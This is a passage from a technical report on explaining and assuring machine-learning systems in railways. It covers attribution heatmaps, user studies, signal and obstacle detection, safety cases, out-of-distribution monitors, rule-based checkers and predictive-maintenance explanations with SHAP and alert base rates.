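A gradient measures how much the score would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. A computer can calculate it for all pixels at once, which is much faster than covering patches. But on its own, the gradient has the same weakness as occlusion. If the score is already close to its maximum, a small change to either shop sign barely changes it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which classifies the ways these methods fail, lists this problem as saturation.

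Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan published in 2017, deals with saturation by starting from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one. The program turns the baseline into the real image in small steps and adds up the gradients along the way. For pixel $i$, the result is

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt,$$

where $t$ goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. The values for all pixels add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the two scores.

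A simplified example shows why this helps. Each shop sign is represented by one number, from 0 (dark) to 1 (lit), and the score is $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. With both signs lit, the score is 1 and the gradient is zero, and covering either sign leaves the score at 1. On the path from dark to lit, however, the score rises until both signs are at half brightness and then stays flat. Each sign has a gradient of 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each gets an importance of 0.5.

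The result depends on the baseline. A pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero, because $x_i - x'_i = 0$. With a black baseline, an unlit lamp at night therefore gets almost no colour, even if the model relied on it. This matters because a railway signal's meaning depends on which lamps are dark as well as which are lit. An analysis team should repeat the calculation with another baseline, such as a blurred copy of the image, and state which baselines it used.

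### Heatmaps that look sensible but are unfaithful

An explanation can make sense to people without reflecting the evidence the model used. For example, a heatmap with its strongest colour on the signal lamp can look reassuring even if the model relied on something else. Gardès and Fel warn against this confirmation bias in *IA de Confiance pour le Train Autonome*, a set of slides from SNCF's research department.

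This can happen because some methods produce heatmaps that depend more on the image than on the model. Engineers can check for it by replacing the model's trained parameters with random numbers. This makes the model useless, so a faithful heatmap should change completely. If the heatmap still outlines the signal, it is mostly tracing edges in the picture. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method, as an example of a method that fails such checks.

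Occlusion can also mislead, because a signal with a grey square over one lamp is unlike anything in the training images. The model may react to the square itself instead of the missing lamp. The score then falls sharply, which makes the lamp appear more important than it was.

Gardès and Fel also point to research on deliberately manipulating heatmaps. A supplier could in principle produce a model whose heatmaps look sensible regardless of what the model relies on. A safety authority that receives only the finished heatmaps cannot rule this out, so it would be better off with access to the model and a way to compute heatmaps itself.

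Deletion is a common test of a heatmap's faithfulness. The team covers the image patches one by one, starting with those the heatmap ranks as most important, and tracks the score. In the shop sign example, a faithful heatmap would rank the sign first, and covering it would drop the score from 0.92 to 0.21. If a heatmap ranked the red lamp first, covering the lamp would raise the score. But the team has to replace the deleted pixels with something, and the test is biased towards heatmap methods that use the same replacement.

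### Do heatmaps help people predict a model?

Even a faithful heatmap is of little use if its reader learns nothing about the model. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested what people learn from heatmaps by asking them to predict a model's output on new images. Fel worked partly for SNCF, but the images did not come from railways.

The researchers recruited 1,150 people online. Each person completed one of three tasks, and about 240 people per task remained after screening. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs. Some also saw heatmaps made with one of six methods. Others saw no heatmap, or a control map that highlighted the most conspicuous parts of the image without using the model. Participants then predicted what the model would answer, right or wrong, for seven new images shown without heatmaps.

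The first task used a model that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a model sorted leaves from two plant families that lay people cannot easily tell apart. The third used a model that often confused two species of fox, and half of its outputs in the experiment were wrong.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last session. Guessing would give about 50%. Grad-CAM produces a coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients from several noisy copies of the image.

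| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Control map | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |

Over all three sessions, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad gave a statistically significant improvement in the husky task. SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and the plain gradient did so in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task.

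Colin and colleagues also found that methods that were more faithful, as measured by deletion, were not more useful, and if anything were slightly less so. Usefulness depended instead on how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model relied on, but not which feature of that part. A reader who sees the snow highlighted immediately understands the mistake, but one who sees the ears highlighted on both foxes still does not know which feature of the ears led the model to choose one species.

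Both situations can occur with railway signals. If a model relies on the green shop sign, a heatmap would reveal the error, as with the snow. But a model may also rely on the right panel and misclassify its signal. The slides by Gardès and Fel describe the French type H panel, which can show up to 18 different states. A heatmap centred on that panel would look much the same for many of those states.

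The experiment is a limited guide to accident analysis. Each condition had about 30 participants, all lay people, who spent five to eight minutes on the task. They also had to learn a general rule from 15 images, whereas an analysis team usually starts from a single failure and can run further tests.

### Later studies of heatmaps

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps. Of the 47 that included a comparison without heatmaps, 55% found a benefit in at least one condition, 70% found no effect and 30% found harm. The figures overlap because one study can report several results.

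The review largely supports the pattern that Colin and colleagues found. Heatmaps most consistently helped people discover that a model relied on something irrelevant. They did not help people understand why a model confused similar-looking classes, which a 2020 study and a 2023 follow-up by Fel and others also found. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) states the same conclusion, but it repeats the results of the original experiment and adds no independent evidence.

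Heatmaps worked better when people also saw what the model had recognised in the highlighted area, for example through similar images from the dataset. For a misread signal, the team could view the panel next to the training images that the model treats as most similar. If these all show a green lamp, the team has a clue that the heatmap alone would not give. Müller cautions that researchers often design such studies to showcase a new method, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

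It is unclear how far any of this applies to railway staff. Most participants were lay people, and the specialist images in the review were medical scans, sonar pictures and chess positions. Only about half of the studies reported statistical tests.

### Signal recognition at SNCF

SNCF wants automated trains to read the existing signals at least as well as drivers do, without changes to the infrastructure. In the system that Gardès and Fel describe, the train carries a map of every signal's exact position and tracks its own location. The software uses both to calculate where the next signal should appear in the camera image, and the model examines only that region.

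A map of signal positions makes recognition easier and reduces the risk of reading a signal that belongs to another track. It also helps catch some missed detections. If the model finds no signal where the map shows one, the software can treat this as a fault and slow the train. The check fails if the map is out of date or the train's estimated position is wrong, and it does not help with obstacles, which are not on the map.

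Gardès and Fel compared two ways to read the lamps. A conventional colour-matching program quickly got worse with distance, while neural networks that used a sequence of images reached about 99%. Gardès and Fel still considered this far from the safety requirements, and suggested designing the rest of the system so that the model doesn't have to perform as well.

Training data is another difficulty. SNCF's partners collected the images for *FRSign* on a limited set of lines south-east of Paris. Andéol and colleagues wanted more variety, so they took 3,414 images from 41 online videos of French lines. They selected the images by running an existing detector over the videos with a low threshold, then labelled every visible signal by hand. Using a detector to select images saved a lot of work, but signals that such detectors tend to miss may be rarer in the dataset than on the line. A test on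 these images could therefore underestimate how often a detector misses signals.

The same researchers tried to extend their statistical guarantee from single boxes to whole images, so that it would also count signals the model had missed. Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be the share of signals in image $i$ that remain uncovered after the program enlarges every box by a margin $\lambda$. The margin should keep the average of $L_i(\lambda)$ at or below 10%. If the model finds nothing in an image that contains a signal, there is no box to enlarge and $L_i(\lambda)$ is 1 for every margin. If this happens in 12 of every 100 such images, the average cannot fall below 12%.

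For two of the three detectors in their original form, no margin was large enough to meet the target. After further training on railway images, one of the two, YOLOv5m, could meet it only with boxes enlarged about 12 to 26 times, which would be useless on a train. Yet YOLOv5m had needed the smallest margins in the box-by-box test, because it proposed few but precise boxes. An assessor who saw only those results could have picked YOLOv5m, even though it missed the most signals.

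### How people judge a missed person

The people who audit an obstacle detector can also misjudge it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments with 33 people each. Participants viewed sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone an AI system had supposedly detected. Müller had placed the highlights by hand to control the errors. Participants rated the system from 0 to 100 and explained each rating.

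An instruction video explained that the system's only task was to detect people and that it could not assess danger, but the ratings still depended mainly on danger. In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the system found everyone. When it missed someone hard to see, the rating was 36 if that person was on the track close to the train, and 82 if they were far away and clear of the track.

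A rating that gives most weight to people in front of the train mixes how well the detector finds people with how much danger they are in. That priority is reasonable, but it is a problem if the audit is meant to establish only how well the detector finds people. A model that often misses people beside the track could get a good rating because none of them was in danger in the test images, but in service a person beside the track might step onto it.

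Participants also gave higher ratings for the same clearly visible misses when they rated each image separately (69 on average) than when they rated the whole sequence (54). Missing a person in two of ten images lowered the rating less than missing them in three or more, but additional misses beyond three made no significant difference. An audit that relied on such ratings would hardly distinguish a model that missed a person in three images from one that never detected the person.

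Some participants might also welcome a false alarm if it happened to be useful. They wanted the system to highlight a pram on the track, even though its task was to find people. To avoid these problems, an audit could first count missed detections and false alarms separately for each distance and position, and then judge how dangerous they are. The participants were mostly young people from a university's volunteer pool. Railway specialists may do better, but Müller did not test any.

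### The safety argument in safe.trAIn

The German project safe.trAIn tried to work out how a manufacturer could prove that an obstacle detector is safe enough for a driverless regional train. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), who both work for Siemens, describe the result in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*. The project built an example safety case, limited to certain functions, and had it assessed.

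The safety argument starts from a list of 22 concerns, known weaknesses of machine learning that could make a system unsafe, such as inaccurate labels and lack of robustness. For each concern, the team breaks the problem down for the particular train, sets a verifiable requirement, and chooses a measurement or method to show that the design meets it. For example, "lack of robustness" has to cover fog and heavy rain for a regional train, but not for a vehicle inside a factory. If all the concerns are under control, the manufacturer can argue that the detector is safe.

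The project considers existing methods sufficient for many of the concerns:

- **Data.** Engineers check the labels, look for bias, and test whether the images represent the intended conditions. Programs can do much of this automatically, but experts must interpret some of the results.
- **Robustness.** Engineers alter the input and measure how much the performance drops. They also run the detector on test tracks or in shadow mode, where it processes real scenes without controlling the train.
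- **Explainability.** Engineers evaluate explanations during training and verification, and write a manual that describes in outline how the model reaches its decisions.

The last of these requirements seems the weakest. Zeller and Schnitzer refer to a general survey of explanation methods for it, but experiments by Colin and colleagues show that people can see a heatmap and still not understand a failure. A stronger requirement would be that analysts can predict the detector's errors on new railway images better with the explanations than without them.

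The safe.trAIn project did not address how engineers would show that they had reduced uncertainty sufficiently during development and could monitor it reliably in service. It could not show that performance on synthetic images carries over to real ones, which matters because nobody can stage thousands of real near-collisions. It also lacked a proven way to identify rare "corner cases" and to recognise scenes unlike the training data. Methods for detecting gradual changes in the input data exist, but the project had not applied them to its train.

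Zeller and Schnitzer assume that obstacles will not change much during the life of a train, since people will not evolve in that time, and so they dismiss the concern as irrelevant. The assumption holds for people but is less certain for the vehicles and machines that might end up on a level crossing.

The thresholds are another weak point. Experts have to decide what is good enough, because it is often unclear how much a given measurement affects the safety of the whole train. Zeller and Schnitzer also accept that the list may be incomplete, so a detector can satisfy every requirement and still fail for a reason nobody listed.

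Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the scope of use into many small sets of conditions and testing the model in each. This would show weaknesses that an overall average hides, but it also multiplies the amount of testing. The project's target is a detector that fails in no more than 1% of encounters. By the 3/n rule, showing this with 95% confidence requires about 300 independent encounters without a failure. The same assurance for each of 50 sets of conditions would require 15,000. That is still feasible, unlike the billions of hours needed for the strictest targets, but only if engineers can find enough examples of rare conditions, such as a person lying on the track in fog.

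### Monitoring the scope of use

EPSF asks in Q4.2 whether a subsystem can detect on its own that it is outside its normal operating conditions. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection when the subsystem has to recognize images that differ from its training data. The safe.trAIn strategy includes it, but Zeller and Schnitzer say a reliable method still has to be found.

One common approach uses the model's own internal description of an image, a list of numbers that the network computes before it produces an output. Let $z(x)$ be this list for a new image $x$, and $z(x_i)$ the list for training image $i$. The monitor calculates the distance to the nearest training image,

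$$d(x) = \min_i \lVert z(x) - z(x_i) \rVert,$$

and raises an alarm if $d(x)$ exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold with ordinary images that played no part in training.

A low threshold causes many false alarms. If one ordinary image in 1,000 exceeds it, a camera that takes ten images a second will trigger 36 alarms an hour. The software could wait for several alarms in a row, but this delays its response, and consecutive images look so similar that a false alarm in one will often recur in the next. With a higher threshold, the monitor misses more of the scenes it should detect.

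It can also miss an unfamiliar scene altogether. A person lying on the track 200 metres away fills only a small part of an image that otherwise shows an ordinary railway line, so the distance for the whole image may barely change. The internal description is another weakness, because training shaped it to capture the differences that mattered in the training images. If the network treats an unfamiliar object as ballast, its description of the scene may be close to that of an empty track. The monitor then raises no alarm for the same reason that the detector misses the object. The same kind of shared fault defeated the signallers' check on the Cambrian Coast line.

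Even a perfect monitor raises no alarm when the detector misses a clearly visible person in good light, because the scene is within the scope of use.

Separate instruments, such as a light meter, do not depend on the network, but they cover only conditions that engineers thought to list. Engineers can test the monitor on other conditions by leaving a whole category, such as snow, out of the training data and checking whether the monitor recognises it. Success with snow would be encouraging but would not prove that the monitor can recognise a situation nobody has thought of.

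The railway must also decide what the train does after an alarm. A driverless train could slow down until it can stop within the distance clearly visible to its sensors, or a remote operator could be asked to take over. If alarms are frequent, either response will cause delays, and the railway will be under pressure to raise the alarm threshold.

### A separate controller that checks the model

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes an approach in which a conventional program checks the model's proposals, instead of engineers showing that the model is reliable. The French company carried out the study for the International Union of Railways (UIC), and Frédéric Hénon of the UIC presented it in Beijing in July 2025.

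In CLEARSY's example, the model examines images and proposes that the track ahead is free. A separate controller then checks that the proposed path obeys geometric rules about the gauge (the distance between the rails), whether the rails are parallel and how sharply they curve. The company argues that with this check, safety rests on the controller alone, so nobody needs to justify how the model works internally. It built a proof of concept with U-Net, a type of neural network that labels each pixel, but its announcement gives no test figures.

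This arrangement is attractive because the controller is conventional software, which assessors already know how to approve. Thomas and Conrad list it, as a "doer-checker pair", among the ways to compensate for a learned model's limited reliability.

A geometric check can catch a road or fence that the model marks as track, because the lines will probably have the wrong spacing. It can also catch a gap that the model leaves where a car hides part of a rail, and the controller can then reject the path as incomplete. In both cases, the train would treat the track as blocked, which causes a delay but no collision.

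The check becomes less precise with distance. For a camera with a focal length of $F$ pixels looking straight along the track, rails with a gauge of $G$ metres appear at distance $Z$ with a spacing of

$$w = \frac{F\,G}{Z}$$

pixels. With $F = 2{,}000$ and the standard gauge of 1.435 metres, the rails are about 57 pixels apart at 50 metres but fewer than 6 pixels apart at 500 metres. An error of one pixel then changes the measured gauge by about 17%. A passenger train at 100 km/h needs roughly 500 metres to stop, according to the material in Gardès and Fel's slides, so the controller would have to work at that distance or the train would have to go more slowly.

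Geometric tests also cannot establish that the track is clear. A person lying between the rails may leave both rails visible, and a fallen branch may hang above them. The rails would still have the right gauge and curvature, so the controller would accept the path. A model might even draw the rails straight through an obstacle, because it has learned that rails usually continue. A controller that receives only the model's drawing cannot detect this error. On a line with several tracks, the model could propose the neighbouring track, which would pass every geometric test.

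CLEARSY's claim therefore holds only if every dangerous proposal breaks at least one of the controller's rules. This may be nearly true for a model that finds the rails, but it isn't true for one that decides whether the track is free, unless another rule or sensor covers objects that don't hide the rails. A laser scanner or radar could measure whether something rises above the track, but someone would have to show that it works in the same weather.

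The controller partly meets EPSF's Q4.3, which asks about tools independent of the subsystem. It contains no machine learning, so it satisfies the stricter wording of Boucault and colleagues. But it relies on the same camera as the model, possibly only through the model's output, so a frozen picture would give both wrong information.

If the train hit an obstacle, this arrangement would let an analysis team see exactly which rules the controller had applied and why the model's proposal passed. It would not show why the model had proposed that the track was free when, for example, a person was on it. The team would still want a heatmap or similar past cases to find out whether other trains were likely to repeat the mistake. Strict rules might also stop trains unnecessarily where snow hides the rails or where the rails divide at a set of points, so the railway would need to explain the model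 if the system often rejected clear track.

The approach is harder to apply to signals. A controller could use SNCF's map to look up the expected type of panel and reject any combination of lamps that the panel cannot show. But if the panel can show both "stop" and "proceed", a red lamp misread as green still produces a valid combination. To catch that error, the controller would need information about the signal from a source other than the image, such as the interlocking, and a train that received this information reliably would have little need to read the lamps.

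## Fault prediction in track and train maintenance

In maintenance, the output of machine learning mostly serves as advice to a specialist, who decides whether to inspect a part, repair it or leave it alone. There is usually time to have a part measured, but a model that scans an entire network may produce far more alerts than staff can check on site, so specialists have to choose on screen which ones justify a visit.

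### A compressor on the Porto metro

Sensors on the compressed-air unit of a Porto metro train record 16 values every second, such as motor current, oil temperature and tank pressure. *An Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Railway Predictive Maintenance* (García-Méndez, de Arriba-Pérez and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built using about seven days of these records, from periods surrounding three faults in the first half of 2022. The model recognises each fault: an oil leak in the compressor, an air leak in the air dryer, and an air leak in the equipment that uses the air. The best version classified 99.62% of samples correctly.

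That figure is weak evidence of how well the model would predict the next fault, because the data contain only one episode of each. The test also gave the model information it would not have in service. The researchers labelled the two hours before each fault as faulty, to see whether the model could give advance warning. After classifying each sample, the model received the correct label and learned from it before classifying the next, roughly 50 seconds later. Once it had received the first "faulty" label, it only needed to match the following samples to that one. In service, nobody could supply that label until the fault had happened.

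The three two-hour warning periods contain at most 21,600 one-second samples, about 9% of the 233,706 samples labelled as faulty. The rest come from faults already under way. It would be more convincing to train the model on some episodes of a fault and test it on others, which requires more than one episode of each fault. The model would also have to stop learning continuously before an authority like EPSF accepted it in a safety-related subsystem.

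The explanations are more promising. The model consists of 50 decision trees, and a program traces each sample's path through them and lists the features that occur most often. The version for machine learning specialists includes entries such as "FFT of Reservoirs from Q1-size sliding window", which describes how quickly the tank pressure fluctuates. The version for maintenance staff is plainer. One example lists abnormal dryer pressure patterns for more than 30 minutes, abnormal tank pressure patterns for more than 10 minutes and unusual airflow for more than 2 minutes, and gives a leaking air dryer as the fault. A technician can check each of these patterns against the sensor records.

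However, the program counts a feature only if its value is above the threshold at a branch of the tree. If low tank pressure sends a sample down the other branch, the explanation leaves it out, even though low pressure is an obvious sign of a leak. The explanation can therefore omit a feature that determined the output.

García-Méndez and colleagues also describe a 2019 system by Allah Bukhsh and colleagues, which used decision trees to predict maintenance needs for railway switches. It explained each prediction with LIME, a method that alters the input slightly many times and fits a simple model to the results. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) warns that LIME can give different explanations in different runs, because it samples the altered inputs at random. An investigator could therefore reproduce a model's output exactly and still get a different explanation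 from the one the specialist saw. To avoid this, the railway would need to store the original explanation or the random numbers used to produce it.

### A robot under German trains

*Safety Considerations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Train Maintenance* (Walter and Hegemann, 2024) describes ARGO, a project in which Deutsche Bahn's long-distance division is developing a robot that drives underneath a high-speed train and photographs it. Qualified staff currently inspect the underside by eye, and the company wants to automate part of the work. Similar systems in Finland and Switzerland only assist the inspectors.

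Torn cables and broken parts are so rare that the company cannot collect enough pictures of them. One option is a model that learns what normal parts look like and gives each new image an anomaly score based on how far it differs from them. In one of the project's examples, a torn electrical connection had a high score. The score shows only that something looks unusual, so the specialist still has to work out what it is and whether it matters.

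Checking a flagged fault against a picture is easy when the picture is clear. In July 2026, an inspection system on a train run by the British company LNER flagged a possible rail defect that turned out to be a snake crossing the line, according to Antena 3's *Inteligența Artificială a confundat un șarpe care traversa o cale ferată*. Earlier in the year, LNER's technology found a minor fault near Retford, which engineers repaired overnight. It is much harder to tell from a picture whether a mark is a crack or a scratch.

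Even specialists may disagree on what counts as a defect. Walter and Hegemann want ARGO's labelling staff to be able to mark an image "uncertain", so that they do not have to guess, and suggest measuring agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa. Suppose two inspectors each mark 15 of 1,000 images as defective, but only 5 are the same images. They agree on 980 images, or 98%, mostly because nearly all the images are normal. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

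$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.980 - 0.970}{1 - 0.970} \approx 0.32$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both inspectors marked images at random at the same rate (the result uses unrounded values). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A model trained on such labels would learn from answers the inspectors disagree on.

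### How Shapley scores divide up a prediction

Many maintenance models use measurements instead of images. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that research on explanations has concentrated on images, although railways also depend heavily on tables and time series. For measurements, SHAP is the most widely used explanation method in industrial fault diagnosis, according to a review cited in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026). SHAP scores each feature using the Shapley value, a game theory formula for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

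In this invented example, a model predicts whether a switch will fail. It uses the current the switch's motor draws and the throw time, which is how long the rails take to move across.

| Measurements known | Fault probability |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Motor current only | 0.25 |
| Throw time only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.65 |

How much the motor current adds depends on whether the throw time is already known. The current raises the probability by 0.20 on its own (from 0.05 to 0.25) and by 0.50 when added after the throw time (from 0.15 to 0.65). Its Shapley score is the average of these two rises, 0.35. The throw time adds 0.10 on its own and 0.40 after the current, so its score is 0.25. The two scores sum to 0.60, the full rise from 0.05 to 0.65.

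With more features, the program averages over every order in which they could be added. If $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The 16 original measurements on the Porto compressor have 65,536 possible combinations. García-Méndez and colleagues derived hundreds of features from them and used 336 in their best model, far too many for a computer to try every combination. Programs therefore use estimates, or shortcuts that work for particular types of model. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) cautions that researchers have not yet tested how accurate the fast approximations are in this field or how they affect people's confidence.

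### What the scores do not mean

A score of 0.35 for motor current describes how the model used that measurement, not whether the motor is causing the fault. Dry slide plates under the rails, for example, could make the motor work harder and slow the movement. Motor current and movement time would then both get high scores, but a new motor would not help. The technician still has to find the physical cause.

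The score also does not show that the prediction is right. If a faulty sensor reports too high a current, the scores still add up perfectly. An explanation can be faithful to a wrong reading, as with the hot bearing at Salem.

If the current in the example were normal, the probability would fall by 0.50, from 0.65 to 0.15, even though the current's Shapley score is only 0.35. The score is smaller because the Shapley formula divides the joint effect of the two measurements between them. An abnormal current alone adds 0.20 to the probability, and an abnormal throw time alone adds 0.10. A further 0.30 appears only when both are abnormal, and the formula gives half of it to each. A specialist who sees only the two scores cannot tell that half of the total rise depends on the combination.

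### Correlated features and the choice of baseline

Suppose the railway adds a second current sensor that always gives the same reading as the first. The model still predicts 0.65, but the scores change to 0.15 for each current sensor and 0.30 for the throw time. The throw time now appears to be the most important feature, although nothing about the switch has changed.

This can happen whenever features overlap. The Porto model uses 24 features derived from each original measurement, so the scores for one sensor could be spread over many small entries. Adding them up by sensor would be more useful to a technician, though it would not restore the original scores. In the switch example, the current sensors would together get 0.30 instead of 0.35.

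Correlation between features causes another problem when the program fills in unknown values from other records. It may combine a very high current with a very fast throw, which might never occur on a real switch. The score then depends partly on the model's output for data that may be unrealistic. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues warn that SHAP is likely to misrepresent how a model reached its decision when features are correlated.

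The baseline is the set of values used to fill in the unknown measurements. Suppose the first calculation used averages from the whole year. An analyst then repeats it with a typical winter current, which is higher, but keeps the same baseline for throw time.

| | Whole-year baseline | Winter baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither known | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Motor current only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Throw time only | 0.15 | 0.45 |
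| Both known | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| **Score for motor current** | **0.35** | **0.15** |
| **Score for throw time** | **0.25** | **0.35** |

Both sets of scores are correct. Those based on the whole-year baseline explain why this switch has a higher predicted risk than an average one, while those based on the winter baseline explain why its risk is higher than expected in cold weather, where the slow movement matters more. If the display doesn't state its baseline, the specialist can't tell which comparison the scores reflect, and an investigator who uses a different baseline may wrongly conclude that the specialist ignored the main warning sign.

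### How data scientists read the scores

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether people who build models can read such displays. They first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Five used SHAP and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), a simpler kind of model that shows each feature's effect as a curve. The model predicted from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the researchers had planted several problems in the data.

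Researchers in one study changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, as can happen when a program fills in missing values with the average, so the model treated being 38 as a strong sign of a high income. Only four of the 11 participants noticed a problem. One saw the odd result and accepted it: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed that two features contained the same information and were sharing the importance between them. On average, participants found 2.5 of the study's six issues but rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7.

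A similar problem could occur in a railway if a sensor reported a default temperature whenever its connection failed. The model might learn to use this temperature to predict faults. The scores would show this clearly, but a specialist would still have to recognize it as suspicious.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on a local explanation represented, and another 16.4% were partly right. The 54.6% who did not understand it at all often mistook it for the model's prediction. In the switch example, someone making this mistake would read 0.35 as a 35% chance of failure.

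Some displays are harder to interpret because they give scores in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$ for a probability $p$. A score of 1 raises a probability of 5% to about 13%, but a probability of 50% to about 73%. Showing maintenance staff probabilities would be better.

About half of the survey participants saw manipulated displays, in which the least important features appeared as the most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they did not rate it as significantly less ready for use. People with more machine learning experience read the displays more accurately and were more reluctant to approve the model. Participants also read GAM displays more accurately than SHAP displays, although the two models were about equally accurate. This supports Lefebvre Renard and colleagues' argument for models that people can read directly, at least when the input is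 a table of measurements.

### What industrial staff want from an explanation

Maintenance specialists know the equipment better than these data scientists knew the census, so they might notice an implausible result sooner. But few tests with railway maintenance staff appear to have been published, so the closest evidence comes from other industries.

*Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026) reports that process experts skipped the detailed scores and went straight to the recommendation. A reviewer who did not know SHAP found the section on its values unclear. The developers removed the raw scores, put a one-sentence recommendation first and rounded the figures, for example from 166.8 to 165 bar. Participants in a manufacturing study, *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve the Interpretability* (2026),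 also wanted a short summary first. Workers' ratings of the explanations varied more than developers', and unexplained technical terms confused some of them.

These studies show what people find clear, but not whether they catch a wrong recommendation. A short summary is easier to read, but it may also be easier to accept without checking. Removing the scores does little harm if readers misunderstand them anyway, but specialists still need something they can verify. The plain-language display for the Porto compressor is a good compromise because it shows which sensors are abnormal and for how long. The analysis team could still get the scores, with the baseline.

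### Why most alerts can be false

Even a good model can produce mostly false alarms if defects are rare. Suppose a model inspects 100,000 rail fastenings, of which 20 are defective. It detects 95% of the defects and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of the sound fastenings. That makes 19 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 4% of alerts are real. If $p$ is the share of defective items, $s$ the share of defects detected and $q$ the false alarm rate, the chance that an alert is real is

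$$P(\text{defect} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{sp}{sp + q(1-p)} = \frac{0.95 \times 0.0002}{0.95 \times 0.0002 + 0.005 \times 0.9998} \approx 3.7\%.$$

This is easy to miss in a laboratory test because developers often use data with many more faults. In the Porto data, about 39% of the samples are faulty. With that share of faults, about 99% of alerts would be real at the same detection and false alarm rates.

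A specialist would need about 17 hours to review all 519 alerts at two minutes each. Any false alert can come with a plausible explanation. If the specialist wrongly dismisses one in ten of the real alerts, they will miss about two more defects, twice as many as the model missed.

Site visits take much longer. In a press release from Machines With Vision (2026), which sells equipment for locating rail defects, a Network Rail manager says the railway has thousands of "suspects" a year. Once staff were on site, finding each one used to take an hour on average, and it now takes five minutes. At these rates, locating all 519 in the invented example would take 519 hours with the old method and about 43 with the new one.

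A test on Scania trucks shows how the same problem can arise in real data. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) sorts trucks into one healthy class and four failing classes. The table combines the failing classes and compares the results with the invented rail example.

| | Invented fastenings | Scania trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 100,000 | 5,045 |
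| Faulty items | 20 (0.02%) | 142 (2.8%) |
| Faulty items flagged | 19 (95%) | 128 (90%) |
| Sound items flagged | 500 (0.5%) | 3,147 (64%) |
| Alerts that are real | 3.7% | 3.9% |

The share of alerts that are real is almost the same, but the alerts are not equally useful. A flagged fastening is about 180 times as likely to be defective as an average one. A flagged truck has a 3.9% chance of a fault, compared with 2.8% for an average truck, because the model flags about two-thirds of the fleet. Checking the flagged trucks could still make economic sense if a breakdown costs far more than a check, but the alerts give a specialist little help in deciding which trucks to check first. A railway company should ask a supplier for the number of alerts and the share of items that are faulty, as well as the detection rate.

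An operator can reduce false alarms by inspecting the same track twice and following up only the items flagged both times. If the model's errors were independent between inspections, the 500 false alarms would fall to two or three, and the model would still detect about 18 of the 20 defects. But many false alarms would probably recur, because a sound fastening with an unusual shape would look the same at the second inspection.

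### Checking items without an alert

The defect the model missed is among 99,481 fastenings without an alert, so the specialist will not see it. A random sample of 3,000 of these would take 100 hours to review and have only a 3% chance of including the defect.

Starting with items that scored just below the alert threshold is more efficient. Reviewing the next 500 items would take another 17 hours and could find a defect that the model narrowly missed. But a type of defect that was missing from the training data may get a very low score, so the railway should also review a smaller random sample of the rest.

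Engineers can also plant defects. Walter and Hegemann mention damaging parts or attaching foreign objects to obtain images for ARGO. If a model found all of 60 independent planted defects, engineers could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it misses fewer than 5% of defects of that kind. The result would not apply to kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

Another approach is to have people and the model inspect the same items separately. Deutsche Bahn plans such a "shadow experiment" to find out whether ARGO misses more defects than its staff do. Suppose the inspectors find 40 defects and the model 45, with 36 in common. If the two methods miss defects independently, the estimated total is

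$$\frac{40 \times 45}{36} = 50.$$

The inspectors and the camera together found 49 defects, so there is probably one more that neither found. This estimate is too low if the same defects are hard for both to find. Ten cracks hidden behind a cover would not change the estimate, because neither the inspectors nor the camera could see them.

Walter and Hegemann leave open how to compare the results, and ask whether a defect the machine misses could be offset by one that only the machine finds. Simply counting defects would be risky, because finding a loose cover does not make up for missing a cracked axle. The comparison should at least treat each type of defect separately.

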